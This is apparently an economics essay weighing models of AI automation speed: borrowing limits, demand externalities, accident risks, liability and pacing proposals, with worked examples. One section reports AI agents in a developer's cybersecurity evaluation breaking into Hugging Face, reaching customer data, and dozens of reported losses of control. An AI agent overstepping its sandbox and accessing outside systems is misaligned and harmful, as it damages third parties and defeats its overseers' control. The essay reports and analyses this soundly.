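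Beraja and Zorzi split the effect of automation on each person's income into an average change over time and a change in timing. At the level of automation firms choose, the average changes only redistribute income, because other people gain what displaced workers lose on average. They then weight people so that an extra dollar a year counts the same whoever receives it, which removes the usual reason to favor the poor. With these weights, the average changes add up to zero, and only the changes in timing are left.

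Suppose that delaying automation gives a displaced worker $1,000 more this year and $1,050 less next year, with the firm's owners bearing the opposite changes. At a market interest rate of 5 percent, the two amounts have the same present value, so the owners are no worse off. But if the worker would give up $1.30 next year to have $1 now, next year's loss is worth only $808 to her today, so she gains $192. Even a government that is indifferent to inequality should count that gain. If the delay instead gave her $1,000 more in both years at the owners' expense, most of its appeal would depend on a preference for equality.

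Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government using these weights should tax automation, and that one which does value equality should tax it more. They also prove that slowing automation need not, in principle, make anyone worse off. Automation raises pay in the other occupation, so slowing it would hurt workers there, but the government could compensate them by limiting how many displaced workers move in and compete with them. That requires control over who changes jobs, and real programs of that kind have had mixed results.

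The case for intervention ends once the transition is over. When displaced workers have settled into new jobs, their incomes stop rising and they no longer want to borrow. Young people choose their first occupation knowing what it pays, which evens out wages between the two occupations. Firms' decisions are then efficient.

### How much slower, and what it is worth

The published article quantifies this with a more detailed model that starts in 1980, when about 56 percent of Americans did routine work. The cost of automating that work then falls at a rate that matches the change in wages, with routine jobs eventually paying about 36 percent less than others and half of that gap opening in 15 years. Roughly a tenth of workers change occupation each year, which permanently lowers their productivity by 18 percent. Unemployment lasts a little under four months on average, and benefits replace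 40 percent of pay. People can save but not borrow. The model also reproduces some facts that Beraja and Zorzi did not build into it. About a third of its workers live hand to mouth, and 39 percent still do routine work after 40 years, compared with 41 percent in the data.

The best policy is a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to between 6.5 and 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the half-life of automation from 16 years to 22. The policy cannot control who changes occupation, so it leaves some people worse off. The table shows the change in each group's welfare as a percentage of its consumption.

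| Version of the model | Workers in automated occupations | Other workers | New generations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | +0.80 | −0.19 | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| People have less in savings | +0.91 | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.24 |
| Fewer people change occupation | +0.93 | −0.35 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Occupations replace each other less easily | +0.78 | −0.21 | −0.08 | +0.19 |

New generations lose because a tax on automation makes firms less valuable and reduces the dividends they pay. The overall gain of 0.20 percent is worth about $120 a year to a household that spends $60,000. That is roughly half the gain that Acemoglu and colleagues expect from the best taxes on labor and capital. Displaced workers gain more. They end up 1.58 percent worse off than other workers without the policy and 0.60 percent worse off with it.

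Estimates of this kind are fragile. In a 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi reported a welfare gain of about 4 percent and advised cutting the speed of automation by at least half. In the later article, they still concluded that automation is too fast, but the estimated gain was only a twentieth as large.

Two of their other experiments are relevant to AI. Software may wear out or become obsolete faster than robots, but doubling the rate at which automation loses its value barely changes the gain (0.19 percent). The speed at which wages diverge has a larger effect, and slowing automation becomes more valuable when the gap between displaced and other workers opens faster than it did after 1980. If AI spreads through offices faster than robots spread through factories, the historical calibration understates the case for slowing automation.

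### Whether transfers or credit would work better

The problem in this model is that displaced workers lack cash, and a tax on automation is a roundabout way to give it to them. Beraja and Zorzi agree that a government able to pay each displaced worker the right amount at the right time could leave firms' decisions alone. They doubt that any government can. It would need to know who had lost out to automation, and when, whereas a tax on investment requires it only to recognize the technology. (That can be hard too, as they admit in the case of AI algorithms.)

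They also calculate the cost of wage supplements that would leave workers as well off as the tax would. The average worker in an automated occupation would need $19,116 over the transition, in present value, and the average worker elsewhere would pay $4,615 toward it. Supplements for the 1980 workforce of 107 million would cost about $1.1 trillion, with roughly $923 billion left to fund after those contributions. The entire US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade is worth $27.6 billion on the same basis.

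The comparison makes transfers look worse than they are. Most of the trillion dollars would move from some Americans to others, so society would lose only the output that the extra taxes discourage. The total is also large because the model treats more than half the workforce as displaced, while the trade program helps a small minority. But the figures show that existing programs are far too small. The tax on automation makes sense as a second choice if Congress will not spend much more.

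Lending to displaced workers would address the problem more directly. The government could make the loans that private lenders refuse to make and collect when the workers' pay recovered. Beraja and Zorzi consider a cruder version, in which the government borrows, pays everyone the same amount now and taxes everyone later. They worry that the later taxes would discourage work and leave some people short of money again, or push the poorest into default. Lending only to displaced workers and tying repayments to income would avoid some of these problems, but the government would again have to identify who qualified.

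Beraja and Zorzi expect their mechanism to be strongest for workers replaced by robots, automated checkouts and self-driving vehicles, because many of them have little savings. AI that processes language tends to affect skilled people on higher incomes, who can borrow more easily. For them, automation may happen at close to the efficient speed without any policy.

The argument also depends on displaced workers' incomes recovering. If AI permanently lowered a worker's pay and left her no better job to move to, she would have no higher future income to borrow against. Her loss would be larger, but its timing would no longer matter, so this mechanism would give no reason to slow automation. Any case for protecting her would then have to rest on the rents she had lost or on a preference for equality.

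## The case that firms cut into each other's demand

A displaced worker also spends less, and most of the businesses that lose sales as a result are not the one that laid her off. The arguments about lost rents and borrowing limits concern the harm automation does to workers. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, examines the harm to other firms and concludes that firms automate too much even by a benchmark that counts only profit.

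### What each firm leaves out

The model covers one sector with N identical firms. Each firm starts with one worker per task and decides what share of the tasks, a, to give to AI. For each task, a worker costs w and AI costs c, so automating it saves s = w − c. Firms also pay to integrate AI. They automate the easiest tasks first, so the cost of integrating the next task, k × a, rises with the share already automated.

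Automation reduces sales as well as costs. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their old pay from new jobs or government transfers, which is the income replacement rate. Each automated task therefore removes this much from the sector's sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Other customers go on spending what they spent before. The firms sell the same product at the same price and split the sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. Compared with no automation at all, a firm's profit per worker changes by

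s × a − ℓ × (average a of all firms) − k × a²/2

where the last term adds up the integration costs. A firm acting alone automates until the saving on the next task only just covers the integration cost plus its own lost sales, k × a + ℓ/N. Firms that set one rate together to maximize their combined profit would count the whole of ℓ. The two rates, neither of which can go below 0 or above 1, are:

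Each firm alone: a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

All firms together: a = (s − ℓ)/k

The difference between them, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is the over-automation in this model.

Suppose the wage is 1, so every amount is a fraction of a wage. AI costs 0.3 and saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30 percent of lost pay, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. There are seven firms, and k is 1. Each firm loses only 0.05 in sales when it automates a task, so it automates 65 percent of its tasks. Their combined profit would be highest at 35 percent. The table shows one firm's profit per worker at each of these rates, relative to no automation.

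| | Other six firms automate 35% | Other six firms automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| This firm automates 65% | 0.106 | 0.016 |

Whatever the others do, each firm earns 0.045 more by choosing 65 percent. But when all seven choose it, each earns 0.016 instead of 0.061, a loss of 0.045 per worker. At a wage of $60,000, that loss is $2,700 a year for every worker the firm started with.

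The higher rate is always the better choice because rivals' automation lowers a firm's sales by the same amount no matter how much the firm itself automates. Rivals' automation therefore reduces the firm's profit without changing the gain from automating one more task. A manager still does best at 65 percent even if she foresees the whole outcome and knows that her competitors do too.

This situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is starkest when integration costs nothing. Suppose AI costs 0.8, so that automating a task saves 0.2 but removes 0.35 from the sector's sales. Each of seven firms bears a seventh of that loss, so it gains 0.15 from each task it automates. All seven therefore automate everything, and each ends up 0.15 per worker worse off than if none had automated.

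### Who loses

Workers lose more than owners do. The average worker's income, counting those who have lost their jobs, is 0.755 at the joint optimum of 35 percent automation and 0.545 at 65 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the 65 percent outcome as waste because both groups would be better off with less automation. They also calculate the best automation rate for a government that values workers' income as well as profits. In the example, that rate is zero if the government values a dollar of workers' income half as much as a dollar of profit.

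The claim that everyone loses leaves out the sector's customers. In the basic model, AI and people produce the same output per task, so the sector makes as much as before but sells it for less money. Prices must therefore have fallen, and buyers who kept their incomes get more for each dollar. Workers still lose, because their income falls by more than a quarter and the lower prices apply to only half of what they spend. But customers as a group gain as much from lower prices as owners lose in sales, and adding this gain to profits moves the benchmark back up toward the rate firms choose.

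Whether society as a whole loses depends on whether the lost demand is a real loss or a pecuniary externality. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that without frictions the lost demand would be pecuniary and would not justify a corrective tax. Their case for a tax requires a friction that stops the economy from absorbing the shock, such as interest rates that cannot fall any further or displaced workers who cannot borrow.

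### More competitors and better AI

In this model, competition makes over-automation worse, because a firm with many rivals bears less of the demand loss that it causes. A monopolist bears all of the loss and automates 35 percent of tasks, which is the joint optimum. Two firms automate 52.5 percent, seven automate 65 percent, and a hundred automate almost 70 percent. As the number of firms grows, the rate approaches 70 percent, twice the joint optimum. At that limit, lost sales and integration costs cancel out all of AI's savings, and owners earn no more than they would have without it.

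The number of competitors can also determine whether firms automate at all. A firm automates its first task only if the saving, s, exceeds its share of the lost sales, ℓ/N. If AI costs 0.8, a monopolist does not use it, because the saving of 0.2 does not cover the 0.35 in lost sales. With two firms, each loses only 0.175 in sales for each task it automates itself, so both start.

"Better AI" can mean several things, with different effects:

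- Cheaper AI raises the firms' rate and the joint optimum equally. If c falls from 0.3 to 0.1, they become 85 and 55 percent, and the gap is still 30 points.
- Easier integration widens the gap for a while. At k = 0.7 firms automate 93 percent of tasks and the joint optimum is 50 percent.
- AI that produces more per task than a person also widens it, because a firm that produces more takes sales from its rivals.

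Suppose AI produces 10 percent more per task and each firm's sales come to 1.5 wages per worker. Firms then automate about 77 percent of tasks, while the joint optimum stays at 35 percent. Each firm expands to gain market share, but because they all expand, no firm's share changes, and the extra output pushes prices down further. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that their measure understates what people gain from the extra output because it adds up money incomes. They do not claim that more productive AI makes society worse off overall.

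Falling wages narrow the gap but close it only if the wage drops to the cost of AI. If layoffs push the wage down from 1 to 0.6, AI saves only 0.3 per task, the firms' rate drops to 27 percent, and the gap shrinks to 18 points.

### Why most remedies miss

A policy changes automation in this model only if it changes what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use this test to assess six proposals, which the table applies to the example.

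| Policy | Rate firms choose | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income, funded from general revenue | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms agree to hold back | 56% on average | 35% |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.6 | 67% | 50% |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

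A basic income goes to everyone, employed or not, so it raises the sector's sales by a fixed amount. A firm that automates one more task still saves 0.7 and loses 0.05. A basic income can even increase automation, because higher sales attract new firms and more competition leads to more automation. Payments that go only to displaced workers, however, raise η and so reduce the demand that each layoff destroys.

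A tax on profits doesn't change which rate of automation is most profitable for a firm. If the government takes 30 percent, the firm keeps 70 percent of its profit at any rate of automation. The capital taxes that Acemoglu and colleagues study work differently, because they make AI more expensive to use.

Profit-sharing reduces the incentive to automate only slightly. When workers own part of the profits, some of what automation saves comes back as spending, and each firm has a little more to lose from a fall in the sector's sales. But workers spend only half their income in the sector, and even if they received all the profits, firms would still automate 61 percent of tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because for each extra dollar it gives its workers, it gets back only about 7 cents, a seventh of the 50 cents they spend in the sector.

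An agreement among all seven firms would work if they kept to it. But as the first table shows, a firm that breaks the agreement while the others honor it raises its profit from 0.061 to 0.106. Its rivals can't easily see how much of its work AI does, and by the time they find out, its layoffs and investments are hard to reverse. In a partial agreement, the members count only their own share of the loss, so four cooperating firms automate 50 percent while the other three stay at 65 percent.

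Bargaining between a firm and its own staff also falls short of the efficient outcome that Coase's argument might suggest. Severance pay makes automation more expensive and keeps some spending in the sector, but the owners of rival firms bear the uncounted cost, and they have no part in the negotiation.

Retraining addresses the cause of the problem by reducing ℓ. In the table, firms automate slightly more than before, but the joint optimum rises much more because each layoff does less damage. The gap between the two closes only when displaced workers recover all of their lost income.

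The tax works because it charges each firm for the part of the loss that falls on others, which is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.30 in the example. The tax reduces the firm's saving from automating a task from 0.70 to 0.40, and after subtracting its own lost sales of 0.05, the firm automates 35 percent of tasks. At a wage of $60,000, the tax is $18,000 a year for each automated job. A government would need to know how much workers spend in the sector and how much of their pay they recover. It would also have to observe how much each firm automates, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede is a practical difficulty.

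Whether owners benefit from the tax depends on what happens to the revenue, which is 0.105 per original worker. If the government keeps it, profit falls to 0.044 below its level without any automation, which is worse for owners than having no tax. If the government pays it out as a basic income, half of it returns to firms as sales, and profit ends up about 0.009 above the no-automation level, still short of the 0.016 owners earned without the tax. Owners come out ahead only if they get more than half of the revenue back, in payments that do not depend on how much each firm automates. So although less automation could make both owners and workers better off, owners would probably oppose a tax that sends its revenue to workers.

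### When keeping staff pays if others do

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem, but their conclusion depends on automation being each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) studies local service businesses, such as law offices and design studios, and finds that the same loss of demand can instead lead to two stable outcomes.

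All the firms in the model already use AI. Each chooses between a full team working with it and a smaller team that leaves more of the work to it. The full team's payroll is a fixed cost, which the firm must pay however much it sells. A smaller team saves payroll, but AI fees take a larger share of each dollar of sales, partly because clients pay less for the result. A full team is therefore worth its cost only in a large market, and the size of the market depends on how many people other firms employ.

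Suppose a full team costs $1 million a year and automation halves that. AI fees take 20 cents of each sales dollar with a full team and 40 cents without one. Each firm sells $2.6 million if all firms keep their teams. If all of them automate, half of the lost wages disappears from local spending and each firm sells $2.35 million. One firm's annual profit is then:

| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
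|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $1.08 million | $0.88 million |
| This firm automates | $1.06 million | $0.91 million |

In this case, a firm does best by doing what the others do. No firm wants to automate if all the others keep their teams, but once all have automated, no firm can profitably rebuild its team alone, although each would earn $170,000 more if they all did. With these numbers, keeping a full team is the better choice only when more than 60 percent of firms have one. Near that threshold, expectations can decide the outcome, because firms reorganize only from time to time and have to guess what the market will look like in the meantime.

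The remedy can therefore be lighter. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, much as carmakers in California that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. The payments need no public money and stop once firms have rebuilt their teams, because the better outcome then lasts without them. Rebuilding is expensive, though, and if too few teams are left, the best policy in the model is to let automation continue.

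The effect of ownership also differs between the two models. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, owners who spend their profits in the sector replace some of the lost demand and narrow the gap. In the local economy, AI fees leave the region whoever owns the firms, and Banerjee and Wang show that local ownership can make the trap possible in more cases. In the example, both outcomes are possible if automation cuts payroll by between 47 and 52 percent and the owners live elsewhere. With local owners and the same ratio of sales to payroll, the range starts at 45 percent.

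These are narrow ranges. If automation cut payroll by 60 percent, every firm would automate whatever the others did, and a temporary payment would not sustain the teams. The benchmark is also narrow, because Banerjee and Wang count the incomes of the region's workers and firm owners but not the AI supplier's. A dollar of AI fees therefore counts as a loss even though someone elsewhere receives it.

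### Where the argument reverses or stops

Whether firms automate too much or too little in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model depends on η. If displaced workers find jobs that pay as much as their old ones, ℓ is zero and firms choose the joint optimum. If they end up earning more, each layoff adds to the sector's sales, but the firm that made it gets only a seventh of the benefit, so firms automate too little. With η at 1.2, for example, firms automate 71 percent of tasks, below the joint optimum of 80 percent, and the correct policy is a subsidy of about 0.09 per task.

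*New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*, Boston University's press release about the paper, acknowledges this condition. The researchers expect η to stay below 1 because AI may learn newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them, which would keep people from recovering the way they did after earlier waves of automation. That is a forecast about AI, and nothing in the model supports it.

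The argument also stops applying when AI becomes good enough. Once the saving per task is at least k + ℓ, full automation maximizes combined profit, and firms acting alone choose it too. Cheaper AI alone would not be enough in the example, because even free AI saves only 1 per task, but the condition is met when k falls to 0.35. The tax then has no excess automation to correct. A problem of distribution remains, since workers now live on the 30 percent of their old pay that they recover.

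At that point, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a basic income funded by a tax on profits, the two policies that did nothing during the transition. The profit tax still doesn't change firms' decisions, which is now an advantage, and the basic income supports both workers and sales. They add that firms gain from the extra spending. But if workers spend half their income in the sector, each dollar of tax brings back only 50 cents in sales, so owners as a group would still pay for most of it.

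### How large the effect could be

The example assumes that workers spend half their income in the sector that laid them off, which is true of few industries. For customer support software, λ might be 2 percent at most, so the demand loss per task would be 0.014 and the gap between the two rates about one percentage point. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry cut spending in all the others. Counting every industry raises λ again, but it also includes the firms where owners and AI companies spend what they receive, so the size of the effect depends on how much of that money comes back as demand. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation can raise or lower total consumption, depending in part on who receives the income.

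The clearest sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs, because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for it in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many competing firms are automating at the same time. Faler reports that overall US corporate profits were soaring in 2026. The effect would not show up in national figures, however, until displacement was much larger. Boston University therefore describes the finding as "a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis".

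## The case that firms ignore accidents and other harms to outsiders

Over-automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model disappears once AI becomes good enough. But accidents and misuse can do more harm as AI improves, because a system that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. Much of this harm falls on people who neither sell nor use the AI, and some may be irreversible. A firm that deploys early exposes other people to a risk before anyone knows how large that risk is.

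### Why it can pay to wait

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. After a disaster, every sector using the new technology does damage each year in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Most sectors should then switch back to the old technology, but some cannot. For example, schools may be unable to remove language models from classrooms even after finding that students learn less.

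In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Nobody knows at the start whether one is coming, so each year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety. If a disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is between one and five times what a sector produces with it.

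Suppose the damage in a sector would be three times output, and that after 30 years without a disaster the sector could produce $100 a year with the old technology or $120 with the new one. Waiting then costs it $20 a year. The chance that a disaster strikes in the next year and leaves the sector stuck is only 0.13 percent, but being stuck would cost about $22,100 in today's money, mostly from damage that continues for good. The expected loss is therefore about $29, more than the $20 cost of waiting, so the sector should wait until around year 35 to switch.

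A firm that bears only part of the damage expects a smaller loss. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, firms bear the square root of the damage, which in this sector is about 1.7 times output instead of 3. The firm's expected loss is then $15 a year, less than the $20 it gains, so it has already switched in about year 27.

The table applies their formula to all sectors. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent.

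| Quiet years so far | Chance a disaster is still coming | Best share of sectors (2.6%) | Share firms choose (2.6%) | Best share of sectors (3.8%) | Share firms choose (3.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

The technology that improves faster should take longer to spread through the whole economy, almost 60 years instead of a little over 40, partly because its damage also grows faster. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year, so a yearly loss that starts at $1 and grows by 2.6 percent a year is equivalent to losing about $71 today, while one that grows by 3.8 percent is equivalent to losing $500. A short delay also matters little when most of the benefit is far in the future. If the damage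 is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement means adoption should be faster, though still gradual.

I would not read the decades in the table as a forecast or as advice. Nobody has measured the chance of a disaster, and the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so nothing is lost at first by waiting. If the new technology were 20 percent better from the start, the first sectors should adopt it in year 3 instead of year 18, but the last would still wait until about year 35.

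Firms can also adopt AI in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so one of the most harmful uses would come early. A single charge on all uses of AI could delay adoption in every sector but not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", which bars AI from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough and lets firms in other sectors choose when to adopt it.

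### Harms that show up only in use

This model assumes that society learns at the same speed whether every firm uses the technology or none does. Joshua Gans objects to that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

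Gans's model has two periods. The more widely firms use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose full use brings $100 of benefits in each period, but there is a 40 percent chance that AI is harmful and does $300 of damage. Using AI for one period loses $20 on average. But there is a 60 percent chance that it proves safe and brings another $100 in the second period, worth perhaps $90 today. If it proves harmful, everyone stops using it. The trial is therefore worth $34 on average.

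The table shows how widely AI should be used in the first period under the same assumptions.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, can withdraw | Learning from use, cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The chance to learn from using AI is a reason to adopt it faster if society can later withdraw it. If society cannot, learning makes an optimistic government more cautious but can make a mildly pessimistic one bolder, since a partial rollout might show that AI is safe. If society can learn about AI without using it, the reason to hurry disappears, and Gans reaches the same answer as Acemoglu and Lensman do for irreversible adoption, which is to delay or at least not speed up.

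The disagreement is mostly about which harms pre-screening can catch. Gans accepts that it works for drugs and building codes, and doubts it most where AI interacts with human behavior. Acemoglu and Lensman list learning through early adoption as a question for future work. Gans also studies only what a government should aim for and leaves out firms' own incentives, so his model doesn't show that firms would choose the right speed. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, which is more restrictive than letting every firm deploy at will.

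### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

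The harm to outsiders came from a developer's test, before any customer had used the models. Such tests are a form of lab learning, which Gans treats as harmless to outsiders, as do Acemoglu and Lensman.

Hugging Face bore the first costs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding affected systems, replacing credentials, bringing in outside specialists and having staff respond around the clock. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. The agents reached five customer datasets.

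OpenAI also bore costs. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, estimates that the computing OpenAI used to investigate was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and quotes an OpenAI engineer who said the company was slowing research to improve security. She points to the legal stakes and OpenAI's planned stock market listing as reasons for the effort. Concern for its reputation therefore makes a developer take some of the harm into account even when no court is involved. But this applies only to incidents the public hears about, and California alleges that OpenAI disclosed 27 losses of control and later acknowledged more than 80 to investigators.

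The case supports both sides of the argument about learning. The industry learned a good deal from a real incident. OpenAI found four other services that its agents had breached, and Anthropic, a rival developer, searched its own records and found three similar cases. But OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without accidents is evidence that the technology is safer, which holds only if someone would have noticed an accident.

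Most of the damage seems to have been repairable, so this was not a disaster in their sense. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but the break-in is weak evidence about how likely such a loss is.

### What the law makes a developer pay

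California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under its law against unfair business practices and its public nuisance law. The Attorney General's Office calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", says that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, and argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Costs that fall on the public in this way are close to the textbook definition of an externality. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

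The payments California wants fit the economics less closely. It asks for penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for each proven violation, along with court orders, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The penalties would depend on how many violations a court counted, not on how much damage the agents did. They would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 agents, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The $3.5 million would be less than the low estimate of what OpenAI spent on its own investigation. The payments might not cover Hugging Face's costs, because restitution returns what a defendant improperly obtained rather than what a victim spent on repairs.

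Hugging Face could seek damages itself, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was not taking legal action, TechSpot reported in July. He asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for security research. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either.

Damages can follow the harm more closely than fixed penalties can. Florida sought damages in June 2026 when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, on grounds that include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). A developer pays under negligence only if it took too little care, but under strict liability it pays for the harm however careful it was. When a careful developer faces only negligence claims, it can therefore decide how many risky tests to run, and how soon, without counting the accidents that happen despite its care. Strict liability makes it count those accidents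 too. The law is unsettled for AI agents, and Forlini notes that it is unclear whether courts should treat them as extensions of the company.

No form of liability can make a company pay more than it owns. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected harm of $100 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion, and less if victims might fail to prove their case. Payment also comes after the event, so it cannot undo permanent harm.

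Smaller harms fall below the ceiling on liability. For these harms, liability has an advantage over rules set in advance, because nobody has to guess which projects are dangerous. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, though the best approach depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits.

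### Developers who ask for a speed limit

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each firm is the only one in its sector, so it loses only its own output by waiting. AI developers may also lose customers to competitors that don't wait, which gives them another reason to hurry.

Suppose a three-month wait costs each of two developers $1 billion if both wait, but costs a developer $5 billion if it waits alone. Each developer's wait lowers the expected damage from accidents by $4 billion, of which $0.8 billion would have fallen on each developer, perhaps through lost public trust, and the rest on outsiders. A developer that waits alone gives up $5 billion to save itself $0.8 billion. If a rule makes both wait, each gives up $1 billion and saves $1.6 billion. So neither will wait voluntarily, but both should want the government to require it.

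In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be using regulation for their own benefit.

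The plea does not settle which description is right. The two developers in the example would ask for the same rule even if they thought accidents were negligible, provided it kept a newcomer from taking $2 billion of sales from each. Asking to be bound is also self-interested in a genuine race, so both explanations can be true at once. A company that asks for a limit but keeps going at full speed without one is not necessarily insincere, because a race would lead it to do the same.

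The contents of a proposal are more informative. Assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a large lab as for a small one. At $50 million a year, they would take 0.5% of sales at a company that sells $10 billion and 50% at one that sells $100 million. Those parts of Amodei's plan could protect incumbents, unless the law exempts smaller developers. The waiting period is harder to explain as protection because it binds whoever has just built a much stronger model and gives everyone behind time to catch up. It could still favor a leader that expected a rival to overtake it soon.

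I read these requests as modest evidence that developers feel pushed to go faster than they would like. The case for a limit also depends on how much damage the speed does, which the requests don't show, and on who is covered. A limit on American labs alone would leave them in the position of the developer that waits alone, which is presumably why the letter calls for an international effort.

### Tests and waiting periods

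A mandatory test before release does not make a developer account for the harm it may do to others, because the test gives it no reason to be more careful than passing requires. The test's advantage over liability is that it applies before the damage occurs, so it can address harms too large for any company to pay for.

A check at the point of release will miss harms that take time or many users to appear. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but has broader effects on behavior once people use it. Such a check would also have come too late for Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during testing. Rules would have to cover the tests as well, including how developers isolate and monitor them. In its suit, California is in effect asking a judge for such rules.

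A waiting period is the remedy closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which people learn simply by waiting. But 90 days is very short on their assumptions. If there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that takes 20 years to appear on average, 90 days without one lowers the estimate only to 19.8 percent. For the estimate to fall to 10 percent, any existing problem would have to come to light within about four months on average. So a 90-day wait makes sense if people are actively looking for problems and are good at finding them, but makes little sense otherwise. *Radical Optionality* argues for building governments' capacity to oversee AI now, before anyone knows how much they will need. Taxes on AI could help pay for it, as Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.

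Gans's objection to delay has less force against Amodei's proposal, which would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. On its face, the proposal would not stop customers from using the model for other work during that time. Developers could keep learning from that work, though they would learn less about the use they had postponed.

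## The case that AI is being deployed too slowly

Gans counts the loss of what society could learn by using AI as one drawback of delay. A potentially larger loss is the benefit to customers, other firms and future employees that the deploying firm cannot charge for. Ignoring these benefits distorts a firm's decision, as ignoring harms does, but leads it to deploy too little.

### Gains that the firm does not keep

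Customers gain when AI lets a firm lower its price, but a profit-maximizing firm ignores that gain when deciding whether to adopt AI. Suppose a firm with no close rivals sells 20,000 property surveys a year at $80 each, and AI would cut the cost of producing each one from $60 to $50. If every $1 off the price brings in 1,000 more customers, the firm maximizes its profit by charging $75 and selling 25,000. Its profit rises by $225,000 a year, and its customers gain $112,500. If running the new process costs a further $300,000 a year, the firm won't adopt it, although the total gain of $337,500 would exceed that cost, before counting any loss to workers.

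When one firm develops a use for AI, others can gain by copying it. An insurer might spend $1 million working out how to use AI to handle claims, then save $300,000 a year. If rivals copy the method after three years and competition passes the savings on to customers, the insurer has lost $100,000 by going first. Each insurer would therefore rather wait for another to go first, even though ten insurers using the method would together save $3 million a year, enough for society to recover the cost in four months.

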